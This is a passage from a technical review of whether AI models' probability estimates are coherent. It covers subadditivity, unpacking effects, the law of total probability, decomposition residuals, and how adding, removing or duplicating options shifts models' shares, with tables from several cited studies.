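Jev gave single labels an average probability of 0.380, which is 0.047 above one third. Over three labels, that excess adds up to 0.14, the full amount by which its three-way total exceeds 1.

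The table also suggests that Jev could resemble people for reasons other than those in support theory. Jev's probabilities for X and "not X" sum to 1.05 on average, while its three-way totals average 1.14. This appears to match support theory, which predicts that two-way sums will be accurate and longer ones too high. But a model that gave single labels slightly too much probability and handled "not" correctly would produce the same contrast, whatever the reason for the excess, because a two-way sum includes the excess from one label and a three-way sum includes it from three.

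One candidate reason is the misreading that Costello and Watts proposed for human memory, which makes the average estimate P + d − 2dP at an error rate of d. At P = 1/3 the estimate is d/3 too high, and at P = 2/3 it is d/3 too low. An error rate of 0.14 then gives

- +0.047 for single labels, where Jev shows +0.047
- −0.047 for "Y or Z", where Jev shows −0.043
- a total of 1 + d, or 1.14, for three separate labels, where Jev shows 1.14
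- a total of exactly 1 for X and "Y or Z", where Jev shows 1.004

That is a good fit for a theory with one adjustable number. The Bayesian Sampler fits equally well because it predicts the same averages. So does a model in which the judge starts every yes/no question at one half, giving each answer an equal share, and moves only 72% of the way to the right answer. All three predict judgments pulled toward one half, which raises probabilities of one third and lowers probabilities of two thirds.

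Two results don't fit a simple pull, though. First, "not X" is the same event as "Y or Z", so its average should also be about 0.047 too low, but it is 0.007 too high. Second, with d at 0.14, no estimate should average below 0.14 or above 0.86, but some of Jev's answers are as extreme as 0.01 or 0.99. Jev's answers also vary too little from one request to the next for random error to explain this. If there is a pull, it must be much weaker on some items than on others.

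Jev's answers are less consistent when its probabilities are further from 0 and 1. When its probability for a label was between 0.3 and 0.7, the sum of its answers to "is X" and "is not X" differed from 1 by 0.142 on average. When the probability was below 0.1 or above 0.9, the average difference was only 0.018. In the middle range the sum was usually too high, by 0.13 on average, so Jev leaned toward "yes" on both questions. A pull toward one half cannot explain this, because it would move the two answers by equal amounts in opposite directions. A tendency to agree with whatever the question proposes would explain it, but would also raise the answers to "Y or Z", which are too low, so Jev probably has at least two biases.

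### Naming the other two labels

The test of the unpacking effect compares "is not X" with "is Y or Z". Jev gave "is Y or Z" a probability 0.050 lower than "is not X", and Qwen's token probability was 0.063 lower. Both differences are clearly distinguishable from zero, but support theory predicts that "is Y or Z" would get the higher probability.

At first sight this looks like one finding in two models. Li and colleagues also report the averages by question form for each dataset, and these make it look more like two unrelated findings:

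| | Sentence pairs | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, "not X" | 0.696 | 0.638 |
| Jev, "Y or Z" | 0.624 | 0.624 |
| Difference | −0.072 | −0.014 |
| Qwen token probability, "not X" | 0.494 | 0.505 |
| Qwen token probability, "Y or Z" | 0.396 | 0.502 |
| Difference | −0.098 | −0.003 |

Most of the reversal comes from the sentence pairs. On the medical questions it is small for Jev and practically absent for Qwen. The reason for this difference between datasets varies by model. Jev's average for the named pair is the same in both, but its answers to "not X" are higher for the sentence pairs. Qwen's answers to "not X" hardly change, but its answers to the named pair drop. The matching signs therefore don't justify concluding that language models in general give less probability to an event when a question names its parts.

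Part of Qwen's drop may also come from the readout. For about 30% of the "Y or Z" questions, the tokens "yes" and "no" together had a probability below 0.8 before rescaling, compared with 1.5% of the "is not X" questions. The model was often about to begin its answer with another word. When Li and colleagues excluded those cases, the average gap between 1 and the summed probabilities of X and "Y or Z" fell from 0.343 to 0.278.

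The design has a more basic limitation. Every question, including "is not X", comes right after a paragraph that names and defines all three labels. In the example of the friend who is late for dinner, this would be like telling someone that the cause was heavy traffic, a missed train or a forgotten appointment, and then asking either whether it was "not traffic" or whether it was "either a missed train or a forgotten appointment". Neither question can bring to mind a cause that the other leaves out. In Tversky and Koehler's study, by contrast, the question about "a natural cause" mentioned no disease.

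The experiment therefore cannot detect unawareness, and the lack of an unpacking effect is no evidence that Jev or Qwen would consider every possibility in another setting. The experiment does test a narrower idea, that repeating the names of possibilities already listed is enough to make them seem more probable. Neither model showed this effect, although the definitions may have drawn as much attention to the labels as a second mention could.

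This design also makes Jev's total of 1.14 more informative. The definitions name every label in every question, so the excess over 1 cannot come from some questions mentioning a label that others omit.

### One model, two readouts

Li and colleagues' main comparison was between "is X" and "is not X". With three labels per item, it covers 480 pairs of answers.

| | Jev | Qwen, token probability | Qwen, stated probability |
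|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average sum | 1.05 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Pairs with both answers above 0.5 | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with both answers below 0.5 | 1 | 196 | 10 |

Judged by its token probabilities, Qwen rejected both a statement and its opposite in 196 pairs. The average probability was 0.11 for "the label is entailment" and 0.42 for "the label is not entailment", which sum to 0.53 instead of 1. When Qwen stated its probabilities for the same questions, it erred toward accepting both.

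Qwen's stated probabilities were also very coarse. It used only eight different values across 960 answers, and 70% of the answers were either 0.05 or 0.95. This explains why its stated probabilities missed a sum of 1 by more than 0.1 in just 12% of pairs, compared with 19% for Jev, yet their average miss was about twice Jev's. If a model writes 0.05 for a statement and 0.95 for its opposite, the sum is exactly 1, but if it writes 0.95 for both, the sum is off by 0.9.

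The choice of readout can even reverse a finding of subadditivity. Li and colleagues report the sum over all three labels only for Qwen's token probabilities, but the sum for its stated probabilities can be calculated from the averages. Over all 160 items it is about 1.03, which is too close to 1 to count as a deviation, but only because two opposite errors nearly cancel. The stated probabilities sum to about 0.91 on the sentence pairs and about 1.22 on the medical questions. The token probabilities for the same medical questions sum to about 0.82. On those questions, Qwen would therefore look more subadditive than Jev if only stated probabilities were measured, and less subadditive if only token probabilities were.

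Jev might look more coherent only because it is more confident, since answers near 0 and 1 leave less room for a sum to go wrong. To check, Li and colleagues selected the 253 pairs in which Jev's probability for "is X" was within 0.1 of Qwen's token probability. Jev's average miss in these pairs was 0.028 and Qwen's was 0.257, so the gap was as large as before. Double negatives, such as "the label is not contradiction", didn't explain the gap either, because Qwen's token probabilities were most coherent on the two labels that produce them, "contradiction" and "negative".

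Random variation in Jev's answers cannot account for its remaining errors. An identical request returned an identical number only 39% of the time, though the average change was just 0.012. To find out how much inconsistency this alone would cause, Li and colleagues asked every question twice and calculated a *noise floor*:

noise floor = average of |(s − s′) + (n − n′)| / √2

Here s and n are the first answers to "is X" and "is not X", and s′ and n′ are the answers to the repeated questions. For a coherent model with the same amount of noise, s + n would differ from 1 by about this much. The division by √2 is needed because the difference between two noisy sums varies √2 times as much as either sum. The result was 0.013, about a fifth of Jev's actual miss of 0.064.

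### Yes/no questions and multiple choice

The choice question, "Which label applies?", gives a second probability for each label. Jev's probabilities for this question always sum to 1, because Jev reports them as shares of a single total. On average, Jev's probability for a label differed by 0.091 between the yes/no question and the choice question, and Qwen's token probability differed by 0.131.

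Li and colleagues rescaled Jev's yes/no answers to remove their surplus, but the average gap between the two formats was then 0.096, slightly larger than before. The formats therefore differ in how probable they make the labels relative to one another, not just in their totals. Suppose (with invented numbers) that three yes/no questions return 0.57, 0.38 and 0.19, for a total of 1.14. Dividing each by 1.14 gives 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. If only the totals differed, the choice question would return these same three numbers, but it might return something more like 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10.

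TypeSafe's documentation warns users about this. It describes a choice question as relative to its options and a yes/no question as absolute, and advises against using a cut-off tuned on one format for the other. The distinction makes sense when all the options might be wrong or several might be right. It is a weaker justification here, because the yes/no questions also state that exactly one of three labels applies.

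The equal-shares account of partition dependence could explain part of the gap. A yes/no question has two possible answers, which suggests a starting point of one half, while the choice question lists three, which suggests one third. Jev's single-label average is higher in the yes/no format (0.380 compared with 0.333), but the choice average must be one third because the three probabilities sum to one, so this difference only restates the surplus. Separating the two explanations would require changing the number of options while keeping the evidence the same, which Li and colleagues did not do.

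It is also unclear which format is more trustworthy. Tang and Zheng cite a study in which rescaled yes/no probabilities were much better calibrated than choice probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) summarises a larger evaluation by Deußer and colleagues, which found across 37 tasks that choice probabilities were well calibrated but yes/no probabilities needed an adjusted cut-off. The results may differ simply because the tasks were different. For now, it is safest not to mix the two formats in one calculation.

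### How much depends on the wording

Li and colleagues used a single wording for each kind of question and had no paraphrase control. They could have reworded "Is it true that the label is not entailment?" without changing its logic, perhaps to "Is entailment the wrong label?", and measured how much the answer changed. If ordinary rewording moves Jev's answers by six points, a five-point difference between "not X" and "Y or Z" could come from the wording alone rather than from naming the possibilities.

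They acknowledge this, and their figures give some reason for concern. The mean absolute difference between Jev's answers to the two descriptions of the same event was 0.060, almost as much as the 0.064 by which its answers for X and "not X" missed a sum of 1. They also cite an earlier audit of Jev on a different task, in which the errors with negation were no larger than those from a paraphrase.

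Wording can matter much more than that. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave the same version of Jev a classic conjunction fallacy puzzle, which asks whether a person is more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and also belong to an activist group. Jev chose the right answer, the occupation alone, in all 500 responses. When they wrote a new puzzle with the same logic, Jev chose the wrong answer in all 500 responses and gave the right one a probability of only 2% to 3%. Over 30 such puzzles and 15,000 responses, Jev committed the fallacy 54% of the time, and its accuracy varied widely with the wording and the order of the answers.

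These are multiple-choice questions about which statement is more probable, so the error rate does not carry over to the yes/no questions that Li and colleagues asked. But someone who had tested only the classic puzzle would have concluded that Jev never commits the fallacy. Results from one wording of "not X" and one wording of "Y or Z" could be misleading in the same way, even with 480 pairs of answers, because every pair uses those wordings.

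The study has other limits, most of which Li and colleagues state. It covers only two datasets, both in English with three labels each. Both are public, so either model may have been trained on their items. A reasoning mode or a larger model might well do better than Qwen, as GPT-5's nearly perfect totals for two candidates suggest. The Jev results are for version 1.13, and AI Engineer mentions a later version.

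A model could pass every coherence check while ignoring the text, by answering one third to every "is X" question and two thirds to every "is not X" and "Y or Z" question. Jev and Qwen did not ignore the text. The label with the highest "is X" probability matched the reference label for 64% of items with Jev and 56% with Qwen's token probabilities, compared with about 33% for guessing.

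## Whether estimates for subgroups and hidden causes add up to the whole

Subadditivity tests divide an event into narrower events, for example by dividing natural deaths into deaths from cancer, heart disease and other natural causes. One can also keep the event whole and divide the cases in which it might happen. In an invented example, 40% of the adults in a town are under 40, and 30% of them often feel lonely, compared with 15% of the older adults. The share of all adults who often feel lonely is then 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 15%, or 21%.

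This is the *law of total probability*. For an event X and a set of cases z, exactly one of which holds,

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z)

Here P(X | z) is the probability of X given case z, and Σ means adding up over all the cases. If a model accepts the 40% share and gives 30% and 15% for the two age groups but 26% for the whole town, its estimates are inconsistent, and we can tell this without surveying the town.

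Summing the probabilities of sub-events adds their errors together, while taking a weighted average of subgroup rates averages the errors. Suppose every estimate a model gives is 5 points too high. It estimates 17% for "lonely and under 40" (correctly 12%) and 14% for "lonely and 40 or over" (correctly 9%). These add up to 31%, but its estimate for the whole town is 26%, so the model is subadditive. For the rate of loneliness within each age group, it estimates 35% and 20%. Weighted by each group's share of the town, these average 0.4 × 35% + 0.6 × 20%, or 26%, which matches its estimate for the whole town. Because the weights add up to one, the average is also 5 points too high.

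The pull toward one half, which both the noise account and the Bayesian Sampler predict, cancels too. If the average estimate of a probability P is (1 − 2d)P + d and the weights are correct, the recombined estimate is

Σ P(z) × [(1 − 2d) × P(X | z) + d] = (1 − 2d) × P(X) + d

which is also the estimate for the whole. So a model could have all of the surplus that Zhu and Griffiths found in GPT-4 and still obey the law of total probability.

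That changes if the model also has to estimate the weights. For example, if one group makes up 10% of a population and has a rate of 90%, while everyone else has a rate of 10%, the true overall rate is 18%. With d = 0.1, the direct estimate is 24.4%. But the same bias raises the group's estimated share from 10% to 18%, so the recombined estimate is 29.5%, about 5 points higher than the direct one. If the two rates are swapped, the recombined estimate is about 5 points lower than the direct one. The recombined estimate can therefore be higher or lower than the direct one, even when the same simple bias affects every answer.

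A rough check is possible without knowing the weights. A weighted average can't lie outside the range of the numbers it averages, so a direct answer below 15% or above 30% for the whole town would contradict the two group answers, whatever share of the adults is under 40.

### Populations divided by a binary tree

In *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026) tested current frontier models on populations divided into smaller and smaller groups. They used a binary tree, in which each group splits into two. For example, splitting adults by age, then by education, then by income gives eight groups. The prompt describes a group in words, and the model makes an estimate for that group. Weighting the estimates at each level of the tree by the groups' shares of the population gives an estimate for the whole population. A consistent model would give the same population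 estimate at every level.

Wolf and colleagues report that, across several kinds of problem, models' estimates for subgroups and hidden causes often did not add up to their estimates for the whole. A disagreement doesn't show which estimate is better, so they also compared the estimates with human data in a study of *persona prompting*, where the prompt describes a kind of person and the model answers accordingly. Estimates rebuilt from finer groups were often closer to the human data than the model's direct estimate for the population. Wolf and colleagues call this pattern the *macro fallacy*. It persisted when they changed the structure of the tree and the quantity to estimate.

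A technique called implicit prompting recovered part of the improvement. This presumably means prompting the model to consider the groups without asking about each one separately. If so, the model can do some of the recombining itself but doesn't do it unprompted.

Wolf and colleagues take the macro fallacy to mean that models have relevant knowledge about subgroups that they do not reliably use when estimating the whole. Suppose a model has the right rates for the lonely town, 30% for younger adults and 15% for older adults, but most of the text it learned from was written by younger people, and its answer about "adults" weights the two groups 80/20 instead of the true 40/60. Its estimate is then 27% instead of 21%. Asking about each age group and applying the true shares would fix the error.

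Pollsters have the same problem, because the people who answer a survey differ from the population. *Post-stratified importance sampling* (2026) describes one method they use, multilevel regression and poststratification. The pollster first fits a statistical model to estimate the average answer in each cell, which is a combination of features such as age, gender, state and education. The pollster then averages these estimates, weighting each cell by its share of the population in a census table. This applies the law of total probability, with the census shares as P(z).

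But splitting can improve estimates in at least two other ways, and neither requires the model to have much information about how the groups differ.

Combining estimates for subgroups can average out their errors. If the answer for each of 16 equally large subgroups is typically off by 10 points, and the errors are independent, the average of the answers is typically off by only 2.5 points. A fair comparison would also ask the model about the whole group 16 times, in different wordings, and average those answers. Neither average would remove errors that all the answers share. For example, the order and labels of the answer choices affect models' survey answers, and a tendency to pick the first choice would shift the estimates for every subgroup and for the whole group in the same direction.

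The other possibility applies when a model picks an answer instead of estimating a percentage. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) examines models that fail to vary their answers in the right proportions from one call to the next. A model might correctly estimate that a town splits 60/40 between two parties and still name the larger party nearly every time. Personas help here because the model's nearly fixed answer can change from one persona to another. If the model names one party for every older persona and the other for every younger one, the combined result may be close to 60/40, even though the answers exaggerate how uniformly each age group votes.

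### Do the models know the subgroups?

The most direct evidence comes from *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto 2026), which compared three leading models with ten large surveys from the United States and Canada, on topics from health and employment to crime and values. The models' answers for groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment were less accurate than using the survey's overall average for every group.

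That standard is demanding, since the overall average comes from real data that the models didn't have. Even so, the result suggests that the models lack extensive, accurate knowledge of subgroups. They understated or overstated differences between groups, depending on the topic, and rarely got right which groups differed most. They were least accurate for people with less education, low incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

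Both results can hold at once. Suppose two equally large groups answer yes 45% and 55% of the time, and a model estimates 30% and 70%. Each estimate is off by 15 points, while using the overall average of 50% for both groups would be off by only 5. But the model's two estimates also average 50%. If its direct estimate for the whole population was 60%, splitting removes the entire error, even though the group estimates are poor. The macro fallacy is good evidence that splitting can improve a population estimate, but weaker evidence that the group estimates are right.

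*Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) similarly argues that accurate averages do not guarantee accurate relationships with age or other attributes, so it tests the difference between age groups directly against European survey data. It also describes exploratory analyses by Doudkin (2026) in which models showed some sign of ranking demographic groups correctly, mainly when they gave probabilities, although the levels they gave were biased. Doudkin treats this as a hypothesis, not as evidence that models reliably recover how groups differ.

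A useful experiment would report the error of the direct estimate, the error of the recombined estimate, and the average error of the individual group estimates, all for the same model and question. If the average group error is large but the recombined estimate is good, the groups' errors are cancelling out.

### Causes that a model has to infer

Potash tested the same law on problems with an exact right answer. The parts are possible states of something hidden, such as whether a news source is careful, rather than groups of people. The model has to judge from records which state is more likely.

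In one of the problems, a fictional textile plant may close by the end of the year, and three sources have reported on it. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%. One source, the Vigoum Gazette, reports that the plant will not close. Given everything in the records, the Gazette has a 25.8% probability of being careful. The plant has an 11.4% probability of closing if the Gazette is careful and 37.4% if it is careless, so the overall probability is

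0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

A model answers five questions about this problem, each in a separate conversation with the same records. The first is whether the plant will close. The second is whether the Gazette is careful, and the third is whether it is careless. The fourth and fifth repeat the first question with the added assumption that a completely reliable check has shown the Gazette to be careful or careless, respectively. Combining the last four answers gives the model's *decomposition*, D, which should equal its direct answer to the first question.

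Scientist AI, a proposal from the AI safety organisation LawZero, motivated the study. The proposal centres on a system that estimates probabilities and has no goals of its own. The system can answer a question directly, or average its answers over several possible explanations of the data. LawZero's training method penalises inconsistent probabilities, so both methods should give the same number. Potash wanted to know how closely the two numbers agree in ordinary models without this training.

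#### Measuring the mismatch

Potash measures the gap between the direct answer and the decomposition in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), which mathematicians call the logit of p. The *residual* is

r = logit(direct answer) − logit(D)

If a model's direct answer about the plant is 0.35 and its decomposition gives 0.307, the residual is about 0.2 in log-odds. A residual of 0.1 corresponds to about 2.5 percentage points near 50%, and to fewer points nearer 0% or 100%. A rise from 1% to 2% adds about 0.7 to the log-odds, as does a rise from 33% to 50%. Probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 have infinite log-odds, so Potash replaced anything below 0.01 with 0.01 and anything above 0.99 with 0.99. Using other limits, or measuring residuals in percentage points, did not change the conclusions.

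A residual can be large because the model's answers change with the wording of a question, or because its judgments contradict each other however the question is worded. To tell these apart, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings, beginning "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". Residuals of +0.5, −0.1 and −0.4 across the three wordings average zero and look like noise, while residuals of +0.3, +0.2 and +0.4 look like a real contradiction of about 0.3.

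The calculation treats each residual as a fixed value for that question plus noise from the wording. If σ² is the average variance across the three wordings and r̄ is a question's average residual, then

(persistent residual)² = average of r̄² − σ²/3

The subtraction removes the noise left in an average of three. The remainder can be a lean shared by all the questions or contradictions that differ from question to question. Potash reports the lean separately.

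Seven models each answered the same 1,590 prompts. The table shows the average gap over 90 problems, in both log-odds and percentage points. An asterisk marks a persistent residual clearly distinguishable from zero. A positive lean means direct answers tend to be higher than estimates from decomposition.

| Model | Average gap, log-odds | Average gap, points | Persistent residual | Shared lean | Reasoning tokens per answer |
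|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.08* | −0.01 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.00 | +0.01 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.27* | +0.08 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.21 | +0.05 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.28* | −0.11 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.11 | −0.07 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.35* | +0.14 | 1,100 |

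GLM and Gemini have the same average gap, but for different reasons. Most of GLM's comes from wording, so averaging several rewordings would remove much of it. Gemini's gaps vary about as much, but around nonzero values, so asking again doesn't remove them. DeepSeek is almost exact on most problems and consistently wrong on a few. The persistent residuals are rough estimates because they rest on 83 sets of questions, and Grok's could be anywhere from 0 to 0.32.

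#### No common direction

On average, Haiku's and DeepSeek's direct answers were higher than their decompositions, and Gemini's were lower. The differences were largest on problems in which a claim is true only if several smaller claims are all true. On these problems, Haiku's direct answers averaged 0.22 higher when the problem stated every probability, and Gemini's averaged 0.32 lower when the problem used words such as "usually" instead. Higher direct answers would fit the conjunction fallacy, since the direct question is about whether all the smaller claims are true, but Gemini's were lower, so this is not a general property of language models.

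For every model except GLM, the shared lean accounts for at most a sixth of the squared persistent residual. The rest varies from problem to problem, so subtracting a fixed amount cannot correct it.

As the lonely town example shows, a surplus common to all answers cancels in a weighted average, so it would barely affect Potash's residual. The residual is therefore not evidence against the surplus found in separate yes/no questions.

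#### Where the contradictions arise

When a problem stated every number and required only a plain calculation, all seven models were close to consistent, with average gaps of at most 0.055. Verbal descriptions alone had little effect on consistency. In one set of problems, the records described a faulty pump in words, and the hidden cause was a worn bearing, a cracked impeller or a clogged intake. Six of the seven models had average gaps of 0.11 or less on these problems. Gaps were larger when problems combined verbal descriptions with a chain of claims, averaging 0.80 for Haiku and 0.64 for Gemini, compared with 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

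One mistake in the plain calculations shows how a model can get the probability for each subgroup right but the overall probability wrong. A table records 300 batteries from an older and a newer production line, some charged slowly and some fast. The model is asked for the probability that a battery keeps more than 80% of its capacity if someone charges it slowly, whichever line it came from. Among the slowly charged batteries, 79% from the older line and 39% from the newer line stayed above that threshold. The older line made 54% of all the batteries, so the answer is 0.54 × 79% + 0.46 × 39%, or about 60.5%.

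DeepSeek answered 67.35%, the share among batteries that had actually been slow-charged. Of those batteries, 71% came from the older line. DeepSeek's separate answers gave the correct shares for the two lines and the correct rate for each, so only its direct answer used the wrong weights. The mistake is similar to that of the hypothetical model that gives young people too much weight when it answers for "adults". GLM made the same mistake about fast charging on the same table. These were the only two clear failures on problems of this kind.

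#### Residuals, errors and reasoning

Within every model, direct answers with larger residuals tended to have larger errors, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Direct answers with a residual above 0.5 had on average 2.2 to 4.8 times the error of those with a residual of 0.1 or less, though this comparison includes only two residuals above 0.5 for GPT-6.1 Sol and four for Opus. Part of this relationship follows from arithmetic, because if the direct answer and the decomposition differ by 0.6, at least one of them must be off by 0.3 or more.

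This makes the residual useful as a warning, because one can calculate it without knowing the truth. A small residual does not guarantee that the estimates are accurate, since a model that answered 0.5 to all five questions about the textile plant would have a residual of zero.

Models that reasoned at greater length were not more consistent. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus wrote the least reasoning and had the smallest gaps, while DeepSeek wrote about 40 times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol and had the third smallest. Models from different companies differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared the three wordings of each question within each model. In all seven models, the wordings that drew more reasoning were neither more nor less consistent. Potash did not vary the reasoning setting or turn reasoning off, so models could still be less consistent when they answer without reasoning.

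### When splitting improves an estimate

Wolf and colleagues often got better estimates by splitting a population, but splitting had clearly no general benefit in Potash's problems. The decomposed estimate was closer to the truth than the direct answer on only 39% to 49% of the questions, depending on the model. These shares slightly understate the value of splitting, because neither answer is closer when the two are the same. Splitting lowered the average error for three of the seven models, from 0.73 to 0.66 for Gemini and by only 0.01 each for GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok.

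When the two answers were far apart (a residual above 0.5), the better one depended on the model. The decomposition was closer in 64% of cases for Gemini and 28% for Haiku.

The most likely reason the studies differ is that their models draw on different sources of information. An estimate of public opinion depends on what a model learned in training, and describing a subgroup may bring out material that a question about "adults" does not. Potash's records contain everything relevant, and the model sees all of them with every question. Supposing that the Gazette is careful adds a premise but brings out no further material. All seven models also reasoned before answering, so they may have already worked through the hidden causes when asked for a direct answer. If so, asking for the steps separately repeats that work with more chances for error.

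The combined estimate also depends on the weights. Someone who splits a population can take the groups' shares from a census, while Potash's models had to estimate the probability of each hidden state. On problems that stated every number, those estimates had an average error of 0.13, compared with 0.07 for the probabilities of the event given each state. In DeepSeek's most inconsistent cases, the figures were 1.06 and 0.63. Errors in the weights directly affect the combined estimate, and they have little chance to average out across two or three states compared with a tree of dozens of groups.

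Potash has released the problems with their true probabilities, which should make it possible to measure how much the weights contribute. One could replace a model's estimates of the hidden states with the correct values, keep its other answers, and count again how often the decomposition is closer to the truth. If splitting then helped regularly, the weights would be the main difference between the two studies. If it still seldom helped, that would favour the explanation that models use knowledge when given subgroup descriptions that they don't use when asked directly.

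## How adding, removing and duplicating options changes their shares

A simple formula for partition dependence follows from Fox and Clemen's proposal, in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, that people start from equal shares and adjust too little. For an event that occupies one of n entries, this gives

reported share = a × (1/n) + (1 − a) × q

Here q is the person's underlying belief, and a is the weight, between 0 and 1, given to the ignorance prior. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a similar mixture to describe people's judgments about numerical quantities.

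Suppose someone believes there is a 20% chance that a travel problem delayed a friend who is late for dinner, and a is 0.25. On the list "a travel problem; something else", the travel problem gets 0.25 × 1/2 + 0.75 × 0.20, or 27.5%. Splitting it into "heavy traffic", "a missed train" and "another travel problem", with "something else" as the fourth entry, raises the total for travel problems to 0.25 × 3/4 + 0.75 × 0.20, or 33.75%. The belief is still 20%, but travel problems now make up three quarters of the entries instead of half.

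### The ratio rule

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a different account, in which each option has a fixed strength and its share is that strength divided by the total for the list. The odds between two options then don't depend on what else is listed. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and a shorter name is the *ratio rule*. If three options have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, removing the first gives the other two 60% and 40%. Probability theory requires the same numbers when new evidence does no more than rule out the first option.

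The ratio rule gives bad results for duplicates. In an example based on an objection by the economist Gerard Debreu, a traveller is equally likely to go by car or by red bus. A blue bus then starts running on the same route, and the traveller doesn't care about the colour. Under the ratio rule each option gets a third, so the probability of taking a bus rises from 50% to 67%. The equal-shares formula with a = 0.25 raises it to only 54%. A judge who follows the ratio rule can therefore be more partition dependent than one with a moderate pull towards equal shares.

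This matters for decision models because many of them end with a calculation called softmax, which has the same form as Luce's rule. The model computes a score z for each option, and the option's probability is

exp(z) / (sum of exp(z) over all the listed options)

Duplicating an option adds another term to the sum. If the model scores each option separately, this raises the duplicated event's total share and leaves the odds between the existing options unchanged. If the model reads the whole list before scoring, a new option can also change the scores of the others, so the ratio rule may fail.

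### Five identical copies

Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, gave three decision models (Jev, Liquid AI's d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions) lists that each consisted of five copies of one correct option. The options came from MetaTool (software tools that could handle a request), HotpotQA (passages that help answer a question) and ECtHR (articles of the European Convention on Human Rights that a case may violate). Munot gave each copy a random ID because the models' interfaces reject exact duplicates. Munot also sent each list in five rotations, so that each copy took each position once.

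Each copy should get 20%. The table shows the average gap between the highest and lowest shares given to the copies, in percentage points, and how often the model chose the copy in the first position.

| | MetaTool | HotpotQA | ECtHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, gap | 18 | 26 | 17 |
| Jev, chose the first copy | 36% | 66% | 10% |
| Liquid d1, gap | 77 | 69 | 37 |
| Liquid d1, chose the first copy | 98% | 98% | 97% |
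| GPT-6 Luna Decisions, gap | 79 | 75 | 51 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions, chose the first copy | 98% | 98% | 76% |

In one HotpotQA list, all five options were the same passage about Shirley Temple, and Luna gave them 82%, 4%, 3%, 2% and 9%. The random IDs can't explain how often d1 and Luna chose the first copy, because each ID appeared first once. Random variation would produce some gap between the highest and lowest of five numbers, but Jev's answers to identical requests differ by only about a point on average, which is far too little to explain its gap. Which copy Jev chose also depended on the material, and on ECtHR it chose the last one 56% of the time.

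A pull towards equal shares does not explain these gaps, because the formula gives each copy 20% whatever the value of a, and the models' probabilities are much more uneven. Munot also cites a test by Qiang Liu in which Jev gave unequal probabilities to the six faces of a fair die.

Position has much less effect when one option is clearly better. Munot took 2,795 requests with a single correct tool and moved that tool from first to tenth place. Accuracy rose from 78% to 80% for Jev and from 69% to 74% for d1, so the model that almost always picked the first of five copies did slightly better when the correct tool was tenth. Position seems mostly to break ties for Jev and d1, but it does more for Luna, whose accuracy fell from 80% to 67%.

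A list containing only copies of one option can't show whether duplicating an option increases its combined share relative to other options, because the shares of the five copies always total 100%.

### Removing the strongest option

Munot's second experiment used lists with several correct options, such as two passages that a question needs together. These lists are not partitions, since more than one entry is right, but they can still test the ratio rule. Munot removed the correct option with the highest probability and sent the list again. The table gives the average share of the next correct option, first as the ratio rule predicts it from the full list and then as the model reported it. It covers only lists where the remaining options had held at least 10% between them. (Jev and Luna round to two decimals, so ratios between very small shares would be unreliable.)

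| | MetaTool | HotpotQA | ECtHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, predicted | 77% | 80% | 72% |
| Jev, reported | 72% | 67% | 71% |
| Liquid d1, predicted | 64% | 80% | 70% |
| Liquid d1, reported | 61% | 70% | 67% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions, predicted | 40% | 61% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions, reported | 49% | 60% | 68% |

The ratio rule is off by 1 to 13 percentage points, which is fairly good given how much the shares moved. Across all the lists, the second correct option averaged 11% to 19% before the removal and 53% to 71% after it.

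Even a weak pull towards equal shares should put the second-best option's reported share well above what rescaling predicts when the best option is removed. Suppose a model's underlying beliefs are 80% for the best option, 16% for the second and 4% for the other eight together, and a is only 0.05. The model reports 76.5% and 15.7% for the top two, so rescaling predicts 67% for the second option once the best is gone. But the underlying belief in the second option is now 80%, so the formula gives a reported share of about 77%. For Jev and d1, the reported share was lower than predicted on all three datasets. Only Luna's was higher, on two of the three.

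Other models break the ratio rule by more. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives an example from a survey question about how important family is. With "not at all important" on the list, the model might give 84% to "very important" and 7% to "not very important". With "not at all important" removed, the figures might be 75% and 15%, even though that option had received hardly any probability. The share of "very important" falls, which can't happen under the ratio rule when an option is removed. One possible reason is that the answers form a scale, and removing "not at all important" makes "not very important" the bottom of it.

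Li and Chen (2026), in *JevCascade*, studied removal in six families of open decision models built in Jev's style. They took a model's probabilities for the full list, deleted some options and rescaled the rest. They then used the top remaining option to predict the model's accuracy on the shorter list. Across the main grid of models and datasets, these predictions were within 4.2 points of the measured accuracy, though the prediction for an alphabetically ordered list of eight options was off by 5.2. For two ordinary language models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the same method was off by 1.6 to 15.8 points. Li and Chen attribute the difference to ordinary language models reading the list as part of the prompt, which means that changing the list changes the text the model reads.

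In the decision models, removing options preserves only the ranking of those that remain. When Li and Chen used the average probability of the correct option to predict accuracy, the typical error rose from 1.33 points to 21. The 21-point error is an imperfect measure of how badly the ratio rule fails, because an overconfident model would have a large error even if its odds never changed.

### Splitting one option while its rival stays whole

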